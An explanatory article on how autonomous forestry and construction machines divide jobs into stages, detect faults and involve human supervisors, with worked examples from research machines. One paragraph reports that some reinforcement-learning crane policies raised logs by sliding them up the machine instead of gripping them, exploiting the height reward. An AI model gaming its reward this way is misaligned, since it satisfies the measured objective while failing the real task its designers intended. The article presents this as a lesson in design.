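# Fault handling and human supervision in autonomous heavy machinery

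## The machines, their jobs and the basic terms

Autonomous heavy machines are large vehicles, such as haul trucks, excavators and forestry machines, operated by software instead of a person in the cab. They work in mines, on building sites and in forests. In Nordic forestry, a harvester fells the trees, strips off the branches and cuts the stems into logs, then a forwarder collects the logs with a crane and carries them to the roadside. Owners want to automate such machines partly because drivers are scarce and the work is exhausting, and partly to keep people away from moving machinery. Each job has several steps handled by different pieces of software, so a mistake in one step may become apparent only in a later one. Fault handling is the machine's response to such mistakes, and human supervision is a person's response to them.

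By late 2026 driverless trucks are an established product in mining, but paid driverless work has only just begun on building sites, and new forestry machines still have a driver. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China, though this includes "autonomous-ready" trucks that may still have drivers. Singh's *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (2026) gives 3,832 for July 2025. Komatsu (2026) announced that the 1,000th driverless truck of its largest class, with a payload of 290 tonnes, went into service in Nevada in April, eighteen years after the company's first commercial system. An undated estimate in Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* puts the autonomous share of all mine trucks, surface drills and underground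 loaders at 4.2%, again including autonomous-ready machines. On building sites, Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco firm that retrofits excavators, began paid work without operators in mid-August, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* (2026) reported a Develon excavator's first work on a live site in June. In forestry, Komatsu's *Next generation forestry machines* (2026) presents a new range of harvesters and forwarders with operator comfort among its main aims. Log haulage may change sooner, since Kodiak AI planned to start a pilot of self-driving log trucks in Alberta before the end of the year, according to Global Wood's *Kodiak AI bringing autonomous trucks to Canada's logging industry* (2026).

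### Two jobs, step by step

A stage is one part of a job with its own start condition, action and end condition. Gripping a log, for example, starts when the open grapple (the claw at the end of the crane) hangs over the log, and ends when the jaws hold it. La Hera, Mendoza-Trejo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the feasibility of autonomous forestry operations*, describe how a driver and a forwarder work through a clear-cut, an area where the harvester has felled the whole stand:

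1. The driver follows the trail that the harvester left.
2. The driver looks for logs along the trail.
3. The driver chooses where to stop and at what angle, if possible within reach of several piles.
4. The crane swings out from the bunk, the cradle that holds the load, and the grapple closes on one or more logs.
5. The crane lifts the logs into the bunk, where the driver sorts them by species and diameter if the load is a mixed one.
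6. When the bunk is full, the forwarder returns along the trail and stacks the logs at the unloading area.

Forwarders spend most of their working time on crane work. *FORWARD* (Lundbäck, Wallin and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset of a Komatsu forwarder in central Sweden, includes 18.3 hours of ordinary forwarding, divided into work elements from video. Crane work took 59% of that time, with 7.5 hours of loading and 3.3 of unloading. All driving took a little over 5.5 hours. Short stops in which the driver planned the work, adjusted the machine or answered the phone took another 1.1 hours. These shares are rough, because the hours come from a single site and one doctoral student labelled them without a formal check, but a forwarder that could only drive itself would still leave more than half of the job undone.

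An excavator that loads a truck shares its job with a second machine, which may have a person in it:

1. A truck reverses to within the excavator's reach and stops.
2. The excavator pushes its bucket into the ground, drags it through the soil and curls it to hold the load.
3. The bucket rises clear, and the upper body of the excavator rotates until the bucket is above the truck.
4. The bucket tips out its load, and the body swings back for the next scoop.
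5. Once the truck has its load, it drives off and another takes its place.
6. When the excavator has used up the ground within reach, it moves along and starts again.

A camera can pick out individual logs and software can count them, but soil has no such separate objects. Move the Needle explains that the rotating body, boom, arm and bucket must move together, and that every scoop changes the ground the system must interpret for the next one.

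### Why these machines are hard to automate

A factory robot has a sensor at every joint, and its controller compares the measured angle with the intended one and corrects the difference. Forestry cranes seldom have such sensors, because their makers did not design them for autonomous work. The driver moves a joystick, a valve opens, oil flows into a cylinder and the arm moves. The driver judges the arm's position by eye. Newer cranes have some of these sensors. The crane on the experimental forwarder of La Hera and colleagues has them on its four main joints, but has none for the rotation or opening of the grapple, which also swings from the crane tip like a pendulum. The software can command the jaws to close, but it gets no measurement of whether they have closed on wood.

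Rough ground also makes driving difficult. On their test circuit, Lundbäck and colleagues had the forwarder climb over stones up to 90 cm high with its wheels. The manufacturer gives the machine's ground clearance as 79 cm, so a driver who tried to straddle the largest stone would hit it. Drivers therefore have to choose their path, and how the machine handles that path depends on its load. It weighed 35 tonnes empty and 55 tonnes full.

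A machine's position is harder to measure under trees than in the open. On a clear-cut, a satellite receiver with corrections from fixed ground stations located the experimental forwarder to within ten centimetres. In dense forest, La Hera and colleagues write, accuracy quickly falls to the sub-metre range or worse. An error of half a metre may not matter for a vehicle on a wide trail, but it matters a great deal for a grapple that has to find a log 25 cm thick. Weather also affects the material, since snow hides logs and rain makes firm soil stick to the bucket.

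The machines are also heavy. A 55-tonne forwarder moving at 5 km/h has about as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car at 30 km/h, and it can crush a person at any speed. *Toward Autonomous Vehicles and Machinery in Mill Yards of the Forest Industry* (Abdelsalam, Happonen and colleagues, 2022) describes yards where log stackers, loaders and trucks work near one another while workers and visitors may be walking about. It adds that a fence can increase the danger, because drivers inside it do not expect to meet outsiders.

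*Automation and robotics in forest harvesting operations* links forestry's lag behind mining to money as well as terrain. It reports that mining and agriculture offer larger markets and more uniform workplaces and have attracted more investment in development.

### From fault to task failure

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which mean much the same thing in everyday speech, because each term marks a different point at which someone could still intervene.

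A *fault* is a defect or wrong condition in the machine, its software or its data. It may have no effect for a long time. Suppose the sensor at the base of a forwarder's crane, which measures how far the crane has turned, has drifted by two degrees. This has no effect while the forwarder drives along the trail with its crane at rest.

An *error* is a wrong value or state inside the system that results from the fault. When the crane reaches for a log, the software computes the wrong position for the crane tip from the joint angles. The sideways displacement is roughly *r* × *θ*, where *r* is the crane's reach and *θ* is the angular error in radians. With a reach of 7 metres and an angular error of two degrees (0.035 radians), the real tip is about 24 cm from the computed one.

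A *failure* occurs when part of the machine does not perform its function. The crane control should have brought the grapple over the log, but the jaws came down beside it and closed empty. With a wide grapple or a thick log, the grip might have worked despite the 24 cm offset, and the error would not have led to a failure.

A *task failure* occurs when a stage does not reach its intended result, whether or not any part is broken. For example, a forwarder's loading stage fails if it ends with the log still on the ground. If no sensor detects whether the log has reached the bunk, the task manager (the software that decides which stage runs next) starts the next stage as usual, and the forwarder drives off without the log.

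Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the company that made the sensor, the drift is a failure caused by some fault, such as a worn bearing. A task can also fail without a fault. For example, a crane in perfect order may be unable to lift a log that is frozen to the ground.

The same missed grip can also start at an earlier stage. Suppose the sensor is sound, but the camera recorded the log's position 24 cm too far to the left while the machine was still driving towards it. The crane then goes exactly where the software sends it, and the grapple still comes up empty. The two cases look identical from outside, and in both the machine will miss again if it simply repeats the movement. The sensor needs recalibrating in the first case, while in the second the machine needs to look at the log again.

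### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a machine performs as required for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the machine does its work.

Reliability and safety are different properties. Suppose collecting a log takes five stages, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. All five succeed with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, so about one log in twenty stays on the ground or needs another attempt. This would be expensive for the owner, but not dangerous on a clear-cut with nobody nearby. A haul truck that cannot detect a person in its path is unsafe to run near people, even if it reliably delivers every load on time.

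Better sensors, maintenance and a second attempt at the grip all improve reliability. Safety depends more on keeping people out of reach, limiting speed and fitting a safety layer, which is simple, separate hardware and software that can stop the machine whatever the planning software commands. Reliability and safety can conflict, because a second attempt may save the log but also swings the crane through the work area again. Stopping protects a bystander but interrupts the work. Bedrock's excavators pause and come to a stop if the system detects any fault, according to the company's chief executive in Construction Dive's *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026). Stopping does not always remove the danger. A forwarder that halts across a slope with a heavy log hanging from its outstretched crane may tip over. The safe state, a condition in which the machine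 can remain without unacceptable danger, therefore differs from stage to stage.

One fault can cause either kind of trouble. On the forwarder, the drifting sensor leads to a lost log. On an excavator swinging a full bucket towards a truck at a reach of 9 metres, the same two-degree error can bring the bucket 30 cm closer to the driver's cab than the software computes.

Estimates of safety often depend on assumptions about reliability. Singh describes a simulation of truck collisions at an open-pit mine that drew on US accident records. The estimated probability of a collision during the morning shift was 0.209 with human drivers and 0.017 with a fully autonomous fleet. But the simulation assumed that autonomous trucks rarely fail, and no field data confirm the result. The difference would be smaller if real trucks failed more often.

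### Degrees of human involvement

The supervisor is the person responsible for one or more machines, who monitors them, approves their actions, restarts them or takes over. An intervention is any action a person must take for a machine to continue or avoid harm. The amount of attention a machine requires from a person depends on who controls its movement and who must notice problems.

| Degree | Who moves the machine | Who has to notice trouble |
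|---|---|---|
| Operator on board | A person in the cab, perhaps with assistance from software | The same person |
| Remote operation | A person elsewhere, over a video and control link | The same person, from what the link carries |
| Continuous supervision | Software | A person who watches all the time and can stop the machine |
| Supervision on call | Software | Software, which then alerts a person busy with something else |
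| None | Software | Software; no person is on duty |

An operator on board may already have a lot of help from the machine. Komatsu Forest's *A glimpse into the future* describes a concept in which the machine steers along a set route while the driver controls the speed and concentrates on the crane. The company calls this driver assistance and distinguishes it from remote control.

In remote operation, a person still controls every movement but is away from the machine's vibration and danger. In an October 2024 test near Uppsala, a driver in a cabin at the turning area remotely operated a soil scarification machine, which prepares a clear-cut for planting. SCA, the Swedish forest company that lent the machine, reported the test. The main weakness of remote operation is delay in the link. If the crane tip moves at 2 metres per second and the picture arrives 0.2 seconds late, the tip is already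 40 cm beyond where the operator sees it. *Remotely controlled forwarder crane with VR can be operated despite delays*, from the Swedish forestry research institute Skogforsk, treats delay as critical for crane work for this reason.

Under continuous supervision, a person watches the machine the whole time without operating it. Umeå University's *The world's first AI-controlled forest machine trained in Umeå* (2024) describes the simplest form of this, in which a 16-tonne machine drives a tight figure of eight by itself while staff stand by with an emergency stop. This is a cautious way to run a trial, but it saves no labour because each machine still occupies at least one person.

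Supervision on call brings the saving, but it also creates a new dependence, because a supervisor who is not watching can respond only to what the machine detects. If the forwarder with the drifting sensor cannot detect whether its grapple is empty, it sends no alert, and the supervisor learns of the problem when someone finds logs along the trail. With no supervision at all, even a detected fault would bring no help, and a stopped machine would stay where it was until somebody came across it.

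Remote operation, continuous supervision and supervision on call all leave the cab empty, so an empty cab does not show which arrangement is in use. The counts of "autonomous" trucks do not distinguish between them either. Bedrock's excavators have nobody on board, but a site manager sets the initial plan. The degree of human involvement can also change within a job. A forwarder might drive to the logs with a supervisor on call, then wait for a remote operator to load them. Skogforsk sees remote operation as a way to hand functions over to software gradually, while a person deals with situations the software cannot yet handle.

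## Dividing the job into stages

Most autonomous machines have four layers of software. The mission plan sets out the whole job, the task manager selects the next stage, the motion planner computes a path for the vehicle or its arm, and low-level control opens the hydraulic valves. Each layer turns an instruction from above into more detailed instructions for the layer below, and reports back whether it succeeded. Engineers can build and test the layers separately, and the division helps them locate the cause of a task failure.

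### The four layers

*Towards Autonomous Robotic Precision Harvesting* (Jelavic, Egli and colleagues, 2021) describes all four layers on one machine, a walking excavator with wheels on its four legs. Before the mission, a person carries a laser scanner through the forest to make a map, and an expert picks the trees. The machine then drives between the standing trees and grips each chosen one in turn, without cutting it.

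| Layer | Its work on this machine | What it passes down |
|---|---|---|
| Mission plan | Picks the next tree from the expert's choice | The position of one tree |
| Task manager | Starts each stage and waits for it to end | A request to one subsystem, such as planning a route to the tree |
| Motion planner | Finds a place to stop and a path to it, and later a movement for the arm | A path or an arm trajectory |
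| Low-level control | Follows the path, keeps the chassis upright and moves the arm | Valve commands |

Subsystems also have to report back to the task manager. It sends a request to a subsystem, which returns an acknowledgement once it has finished. If a stage fails, the next step depends on which stage it was. When the planner finds no path to a tree, the task manager moves on to the next tree, because the first may be unreachable. When the machine strays from its path, the task manager orders a new path to the same tree, because the machine may only need a route from its new position.

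The layers often run on separate computers. La Hera and colleagues' experimental forwarder has one computer for vision and positioning and another for the hydraulics. The computers exchange short messages over a protocol that does not confirm delivery, which the designers chose for its speed. Losing a message does little harm if it gives a log's position, which the vision software updates many times a second. When the software sends a command only once, it needs some other sign that the command arrived.

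### A forwarder's loop, stage by stage

La Hera and colleagues call their forwarder AORO, after the Arctic Off-Road Robotics Lab in northern Sweden. Their paper is an early result, from a machine that students and researchers had been building since 2014. It repeats one loop:

1. A person enters the route as a series of satellite coordinates, or waypoints, and switches the machine from idle to automatic mode.
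2. The task manager checks the height of the chassis. Each wheel sits on a swinging arm, and if the chassis is too low, hydraulic cylinders raise it to clear stones and stumps.
3. The machine drives along the waypoints at 2.3 km/h while a camera at the front searches for logs. The software averages the successive measurements of each log's position.
4. About 4 metres from the nearest log, the machine stops and measures the position again, since a camera at rest gives a better result.
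5. After a fixed pause it drives on, about 5 metres past the log, until the log lies almost beside the load bunk. To find this point, the software defines a circle around the log and stops the machine when the foot of the crane has entered the circle and left it again.
6. The task manager checks whether the log's position is realistic in the crane's own coordinates. If it is not, the machine goes back to searching.
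7. The chassis sinks to its lowest position, which makes the machine more stable under a moving crane.
8. The crane swings out and opens its grapple, closes it at the log's recorded position, and carries the log to the bunk. The loop then returns to the height check, until the machine reaches the last waypoint.

Later stages depend on the results of earlier ones. In step 8 the crane uses the log position that the camera measured in step 4, before the machine drove several metres. The front camera can no longer see the log, and the crane has no camera of its own. Any error in the measurement, or in the machine's estimate of how far it has driven, therefore becomes an error in where the crane grips. The validity check in step 6 can reject an absurd position, such as one behind the machine, but not one that is half a metre off and still within reach, because that is just as realistic as the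 right one. In the trial the machine loaded 21 of 24 logs.

The machine does not perform every stage of a driver's job. It cannot estimate when the bunk is full, so the loop ends at the last waypoint or when a person stops it. Whoever enters the route therefore has to plan a trip that fits the bunk. The machine also cannot unload, because that would require control of the grapple's rotation and a camera on the crane.

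The task manager uses flags, which are stored true-or-false values, to keep two stages from running at once. The crane stays still until the task manager sets a trigger flag, which requires a recognised log and a stopped vehicle. The movement back to the bunk requires two more flags, one for reaching the log and one for a closed grapple. The task manager can start the next drive only after the crane software sets a "finished" flag. The stages are kept separate because the wheel suspension floats during driving to keep the ground pressure even, which would give a moving crane an unsteady base. The float is off during loading to keep the machine steady.

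A flag is only as reliable as the evidence for it. "Target reached" is based on measurements from the crane's joint sensors, but without a sensor on the grapple, "grapple closed" can only mean that the software sent the command to close it. The "finished" flag can therefore appear even when the crane has carried no log to the bunk.

### State machines and behaviour trees

The task manager on AORO is a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving from one to another. The validity check, for example, leads either to the log search or to the next step towards loading. There are so few states that a reader can trace every possible sequence of events on a one-page flowchart. *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022) attributes the long dominance of state machines in robotics to their simple design and predictable flow.

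A state machine becomes harder to change as the job grows. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) points out that each transition is part of one state and refers to another, so *N* states can have up to *N*² dependencies between them. Suppose a machine has eight states and its designers add a ninth, in which it waits for a person to leave the work area. Because somebody may walk in during any of the eight, the designers need eight transitions into the waiting state, eight back out, and a rule for choosing which state to return to. Grouping states into larger ones reduces the number of transitions, but each one still ties two parts of the program together.

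Programmers of computer games ran into this problem before roboticists did, because walking and grasping are trivial in a virtual world and their characters soon had large sets of abilities to combine. Their answer was the behaviour tree. Its outermost nodes, or leaves, either perform an action or check a condition, while the nodes above them determine the order. At regular intervals a signal called a tick travels down from the root. Each node that it reaches returns one of three values: *success*, *failure*, or *running* if the action is still under way. Linde, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation framework for autonomous lunar construction work*, define the common nodes as follows:

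- A *sequence* ticks its children in order. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running and returns the same value. It succeeds only if all its children succeed.
- A *fallback*, or selector, also ticks its children in order, but it stops at the first that returns success or running. It fails only if all of them fail.
- A *parallel* node ticks all its children together and combines their results by a fixed rule, such as success when any one child succeeds.
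- A *decorator* has a single child and changes its result. An inverter, for example, swaps success and failure.

A *repeat* node is a decorator that starts its child again after it has finished.

In such a tree, AORO's height check would be a fallback whose first child is the condition "chassis at driving height" and whose second is the action "raise chassis". If the chassis is already high enough, the condition succeeds and the fallback returns success without any movement. Otherwise the action starts and returns running while the cylinders extend, then success. In both cases, the sequence above the fallback receives success and goes on to the drive. The sequence contains no rule about chassis heights, so a designer can move the whole check to another part of the tree, or to another machine, without changing anything else.

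The running value lets the tree react during a long action. Some sequences restart from their first child at every tick, so they recheck a condition at the start, such as "work area clear", many times a second. That single node replaces the sixteen transitions in the earlier example. However, these sequences also restart after an interruption, and without further conditions they would repeat completed work. Other sequences have memory and resume at the child that was running, which avoids the repetition but skips the earlier checks.

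### A construction forklift's tree

Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, describe a forklift for building sites that runs on a behaviour tree. It weighs about 1.7 tonnes, has no seat, and normally works by remote control. For autonomous work, a person first guides it around the site and marks the loading and unloading areas, then orders it to move a certain number of pallets or all of them. A simplified version of the tree has seven actions:

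1. *FindPallets* searches the loading area and records where the pallets are.
2. *SelectPallet* picks one that is close and accessible.
3. *ApproachPallet* drives the forklift to it.
4. *LoadPallet* inserts the forks and lifts the pallet.
5. *ApproachSlot* drives to the place where the pallet should go, on a truck or on the ground.
6. *UnloadPallet* sets it down.
7. *ReturnHome* drives the forklift back to its starting position once a repeat node has run the cycle for every pallet.

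The simplified version has seven actions, but the full tree has 26 nested subtrees and more than 30 different action and composite nodes, and it takes real effort to read. Some of these handle failures, such as by making a second attempt after a failed pick-up. Others handle details that the simplified version leaves out, such as switching between forward and reverse sections of a path.

The tree also defines the point in the task where the forklift stops and resumes. After an error, the forklift pauses at the current action and continues from there if the supervisor confirms that work can go on. If the supervisor has driven the forklift by hand in the meantime, the task restarts, because the forklift or the pallet may have moved and the paused action might no longer fit.

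Finishing each stage before starting the next makes the job slower. Huemer and colleagues compared the autonomous forklift with an operator who had more than twenty years of experience on this type of machine. The operator took 12.1 minutes on average for a loading task, and the autonomous forklift took 14.6. Part of the difference came from computing and detection delays, and part from doing one thing at a time. The operator raised the forks while driving, whereas the autonomous forklift stopped first and, in one recorded placement, stood still for about 10 seconds until the forks were high enough. Raising the forks while driving would avoid that wait, but the designers would then have to decide how high the forklift may carry a load while driving over rough ground.

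### One learned policy for several stages

A designer can also leave out the task manager and train a single program to perform several stages. Kurinov, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated forwarder crane in *Towards Reinforcement Learning Based Log Loading Automation*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Here the policy is a neural network, and no part of the program switches between reaching, gripping and lifting. The network's inputs include the crane's joint angles and the positions of the grapple and the log, and its outputs are small changes to seven joints.

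The stages do appear in the reward, which has three parts. The first draws the grapple towards the log:

*r*₁ = 1 / (1 + *d*²)

Here *d* is the distance between them in metres, so the reward is 1 at the log and 0.2 at a distance of 2 metres. The second part, *r*₂, grows as the log rises and approaches a point above the bunk. The third, *r*₃, grows as the log nears the floor of the bunk and shrinks as the log's vertical speed increases, which discourages the policy from dropping it. Training began with the first two parts together and added the third later. This worked better than using all three from the start or introducing them one at a time. Introducing them one at a time may have worked less well because a good way to approach a log depends on how the grapple will then hold it, a connection that sharp boundaries between stages can hide.

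The best policy loaded the log in 966 of 1,024 simulated trials (94%). The simulation had flat ground, a fixed vehicle and no hydraulics, and nobody has tried the policy on a real crane. Outside its training conditions, the policy's success rate fell to 76% on uneven ground and to 30% with logs 25% thinner. When Kurinov and colleagues adjusted the joint limits of the simulated grapple, most of the loss from changed log sizes disappeared. Much of the problem had therefore been in the grapple model, but the researchers could find this out only by changing the simulation and running it again.

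Some of the trained policies raised the log without gripping it, by pushing it against the side of the machine and sliding it upwards. The reward for height allowed this. If gripping had been a separate stage that ended only when the log was between the jaws, these attempts would have failed at that stage, provided a sensor could check the log's position.

| | State machine | Behaviour tree | Single learned policy |
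|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of inspection | Good while small, but hard to follow once transitions multiply | Good at larger sizes, for readers who have learned the node types | Poor, since the network's numbers do not show which stage is under way |
| Reuse | A changed state requires a check of every transition connected to it | A subtree can move elsewhere if its conditions and data are available there | New logs, ground or cranes may require more training |
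| Fault localisation | A record of states shows where the job stopped | A record of return values shows which node failed | An observer has to infer the stage from the movement |

*Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) supports the entries on inspection and reuse in the first two columns. In its test, a mobile robot arm tidied a home using the same basic skills under both kinds of task manager. Tidying a home is very different from working in a clear-cut, and nobody appears to have run both kinds on the same heavy machine. But the argument about the number of transitions does not depend on the robot's task.

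State machines need less computation than behaviour trees, according to *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026), because they act only when an event occurs, while a behaviour tree ticks continuously. This hardly matters for heavy machines. In Linde and colleagues' simulation of an excavator and a dump truck, the tree took about 0.3 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond step. A more practical difference is that the most widely used behaviour-tree library reads its trees from text files, so engineers can rearrange a job without rewriting the program, whereas most state-machine tools require changes to the code.

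A state machine is enough for a loop as short as AORO's, but a tree is better suited to a job with many exceptions. A single learned policy is harder to justify for now, because it makes faults harder to locate and hasn't been proven to move more smoothly on real cranes. Kurinov and colleagues themselves suggest training a separate policy for each task and switching when one succeeds. That would bring back a task manager, with learned policies as its actions. The ADAPT forklift already combines the two approaches. It uses a neural network to detect pallets and a hand-written tree to decide what to do about them.

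### What a stage boundary specifies

A record of states or return values shows where a job stopped only if each stage has a clear beginning and end. A good boundary specifies five things. For the gripping stage of a forwarder, they might look like this:

| Item | Example for gripping a log |
|---|---|
| Start condition | The vehicle stands still, the chassis is low, and the open grapple hangs over the log |
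| End condition | The jaws are closed and the crane carries more weight than an empty grapple |
| Time limit | 15 seconds, after which the stage returns failure |
| Data passed on | The log's position relative to the foot of the crane, and the time of the measurement |
| Uncertainty of the data | The likely error in each direction, such as 10 cm along the log and 5 cm across it |

The end condition of a stage should describe the state of the world. A condition such as "close command sent" is true even after a failed attempt, though it is easy to program. On the ADAPT forklift, the loading stage ends when the forks are fully inserted or a laser sensor on the forks indicates that the pallet is in place. Unloading originally relied on a calculated height for the ground or the truck bed. This was not robust enough, so the designers added a check of the hydraulic pressure, which drops when the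 load touches down.

A stage's start condition needs its own check, even if the previous stage ended well, because things can change in between. The forklift may arrive at a pallet correctly and then drift sideways as it closes in, so its controller checks the alignment again over the last 20 cm before the forks enter and aborts the approach if the error is too large.

Time limits are easy to forget in a behaviour tree because an action can return "running" indefinitely. A crane that pushes against a stump may never reach its target or report failure. A time limit turns this "running" into a failure that the rest of the tree can handle. The limit has to allow for slow but normal work, since cold oil or a heavy log can slow a crane that has no fault.

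Uncertainty determines what the next stage can safely do with the data. Huemer and colleagues assign each pallet measurement a sideways uncertainty of 5 cm, plus 2 cm for every metre of distance. At a distance *d* in metres, this gives

*σ* = 0.05 + 0.02*d* metres

The position of a pallet seen from 10 metres away is uncertain by 25 cm, which is good enough for driving towards it. But the forks can be off by no more than 5 cm, so the forklift needs more measurements from closer up before it inserts them. If *FindPallets* passed on only a position, *LoadPallet* could not distinguish a rough estimate from a precise one. The same applies to AORO, whose camera error ranged from about 3 cm for a log lying across the path to nearly 30 cm for one lying along it.

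The three machines also differ in when they take their last measurement. AORO measures the log, drives on, and then grips it without measuring again. The harvester of Jelavic and colleagues faced a similar problem, because errors in its map position and its arm added up to about 30 cm at the gripper. It therefore stops beside the tree, turns its cabin to scan the area, and detects the trunk again relative to itself. The map position then only has to be accurate enough to bring the tree within view. ADAPT keeps measuring as it approaches. In ten recordings, Huemer and colleagues turned off the satellite signal after the first two seconds and estimated the distance to a pallet from wheel and steering data. Adding the camera's pallet detections reduced the average error from 18 cm to 6 cm. A stage that handles an object should, where possible, measure that object again just before contact.

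### Several machines on one job

When two machines share a job, one may have to finish a stage before the other can start its own. An excavator must not tip out its bucket until the truck is in position, and the truck must not leave until the bucket is clear. Linde and colleagues use one behaviour tree to coordinate an excavator and a dump truck on a simulated Moon. A parallel node at the top lets each machine run its own subtree. The excavator's subtree first checks the bucket. If it is empty, the excavator plans where to dig, drives there and digs. If it is full, the excavator drives to the unloading point, waits for the truck and tips out the soil. The truck's subtree checks its own load in the same way, and a full truck sets off only when no excavator is still unloading.

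The nodes share data through a blackboard, a common store that all of them can read and write. A planning node writes a route there, and a driving node reads it. The planner has to rely on what the machines report, as it would on a real site, because it has no direct access to the true state of the simulated world.

A failure on one machine should not necessarily restart the other. Linde and colleagues place a decorator above each machine's subtree to change a "failure" status to "running". If the excavator fails to dig, its subtree can try again while the truck carries on. But the top node never receives the failure, so a supervisor would need some other alert if the excavator kept failing.

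Writing such trees by hand becomes laborious as the number of machines grows. In *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees*, Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues (2026) had language models write them. A person types an instruction such as "Load the soil onto a dump truck." The model first produces a list of steps, each with a machine, a skill from a fixed set, and the flags that must be true before the step starts. In this example, the excavator moves to its resting position, and the truck may approach only when the flag for that position is true. The model then turns the list into one behaviour tree per machine, using a template and stored data such as routes and joint angles. A person can review both the list and the trees and ask for corrections.

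The template checks the flags at every tick, before and during an action. If a condition stops being true while the machine is moving, the tree interrupts the action. Sensors set some flags, such as the one for soil in the truck, while others record what a machine has done. The model may create a flag of the second kind that duplicates a sensor flag, so that the system can compare the two. AORO's "grapple closed" flag has no duplicate to compare it with.

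Tsutsumi and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 30 instructions, half for one machine and half for an excavator with one or two trucks. They allowed one round of human correction per step. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each completed all 15 single-machine jobs and 14 of the 15 shared ones. A smaller open model, gpt-oss:120b, completed 14 single-machine jobs but only one shared job. Without human correction, it completed only 6 single-machine jobs and no shared ones. Planning for one machine to wait for another is evidently much harder than planning a series of actions for a single machine. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on one job, which involved two trucks and four trips, because the plan grew so long that the trees exceeded the model's output limit.

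The method has also worked in a small test on real machines. A Hitachi-class excavator and a tracked dump truck used trees written by GPT-5 to carry out a single instruction, to dig once and take the soil to the dumping site. The truck waited for the excavator to reach its resting position, drove up, received its load, and left only after the excavator had moved clear.

Flags prevent the machines from getting in each other's way as long as every machine keeps its flags up to date. If the excavator breaks down before it sets the flag for its resting position, the truck keeps waiting, because the template that Tsutsumi and colleagues describe has the truck's tree repeat the check until it succeeds, with no time limit. The truck has no fault and its tree returns "running", but the excavator's fault has stopped the job.

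## Finding how each stage can fail

Designers need a list of possible failures before they can choose sensors, plan recoveries or decide what to leave to a person. To make one, they take the job one stage at a time and ask what could keep that stage from reaching its end condition. They should also record where each problem would first become visible. For a forwarder collecting logs, part of the list might look like this:

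| Stage | What goes wrong | Class of failure | Where it first shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for logs | A camera connector works loose | Broken part | At the roadside, where the load is too small |
| Drive to the loading position | Trees block part of the satellite signal | Wrong perception or position | At the grip, when the jaws close beside the log |
| Stop beside the log | The spot is too steep for the crane to lift from | Infeasible plan | At the lift, when the vehicle starts to tilt |
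| Send the log's position to the crane | The message does not arrive | Lost communication | At the grip, when the crane reaches for the previous log |
| Grip the log | The log is frozen to the ground | Physical task failure | At once |
| Carry the log to the bunk | The stage assumes a log in the jaws, but the grip stage ended as soon as the jaws closed | Mismatch between stages | At the roadside |

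In five of the six rows, the problem shows only after its own stage has ended.

### What the classes look like in practice

Faulty parts can cause most of the failures in a trial meant to test something else. *LEVA* (2025) reports 50 box pickups by a transport vehicle with legged suspension, of which seven failed. Three failures came from the connection to an actuator, three from the connection to a camera, and only one from the pickup manoeuvre itself. If the engineers had recorded only "pickup failed", they might have spent their time on the manoeuvre instead of the connections.

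Perception errors were the main problem for a log-loading crane in Canada. In *Learning Grasp Targeting from Point Clouds for Log Pile Clearing*, Sideris, Bessai and colleagues (2026) had a trailer-mounted crane clear racks of about 200 logs, one grapple-load at a time. They compared a fixed rule, which picks the highest point the camera sees, with three programs trained in simulation. In twelve trials the crane made 237 attempts, and 58 of them delivered no logs. The fixed rule and the two programs that learned from demonstrations accounted for 43 of these empty attempts, and in 22 of the 43 the crane had aimed at the rack or at stray camera points instead of wood.

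The fixed rule had a fault that did no harm while the pile was high. Its designers had marked boxes around the rack's poles to exclude them, but the boxes relied on a calibration that drifts. In the last third of the trials, points on the poles stood above the remaining logs, and the rule began to select those points.

A plan is infeasible if the machine cannot carry it out. SAHA, the autonomous harvester in *DigiForest* (2026), checks whether a tree is within reach before moving its arm, and drives closer if it is not. The ground can also make a plan infeasible, because on some terrain the harvester's balancing controller cannot keep stable contact. The developers placed many simulated copies of the machine on random ground and recorded where the copies failed to find a footing. They then trained a program to predict such places from the shape of the terrain, so that the path planner can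 avoid them.

In a physical task failure, the machine carries out a feasible plan, but the material keeps it from completing the task. In one of the Canadian trials, the grapple choked four times on a steep mound, meaning it had too much wood between its jaws to close. The commanded depths were within the range that had worked elsewhere, but the same depth can enclose more logs on a steep flank than on a level pile.

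A late message can do more damage than a lost one, because the receiver may treat it as current. At AORO's driving speed of 2.3 km/h, the vehicle moves 64 cm in one second. A log's position measured relative to the vehicle is therefore off by 64 cm after one second, unless the receiver knows when the camera took the measurement and corrects for the movement.

Mismatches between stages are the hardest to foresee, because each stage passes its own tests. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs detected touchdown, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, yet nobody had included it in the software requirements. The legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, but the landing software started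 early to spread the load on the processor, so it took the false signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a machine. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, divide it into five steps:

1. Divide the system into components, including the software.
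2. Write down what each component is for.
3. List the ways in which each component can fail, with the causes and the effects on the whole system.
4. Score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores.
5. Choose measures to prevent the failure or reduce its effects.

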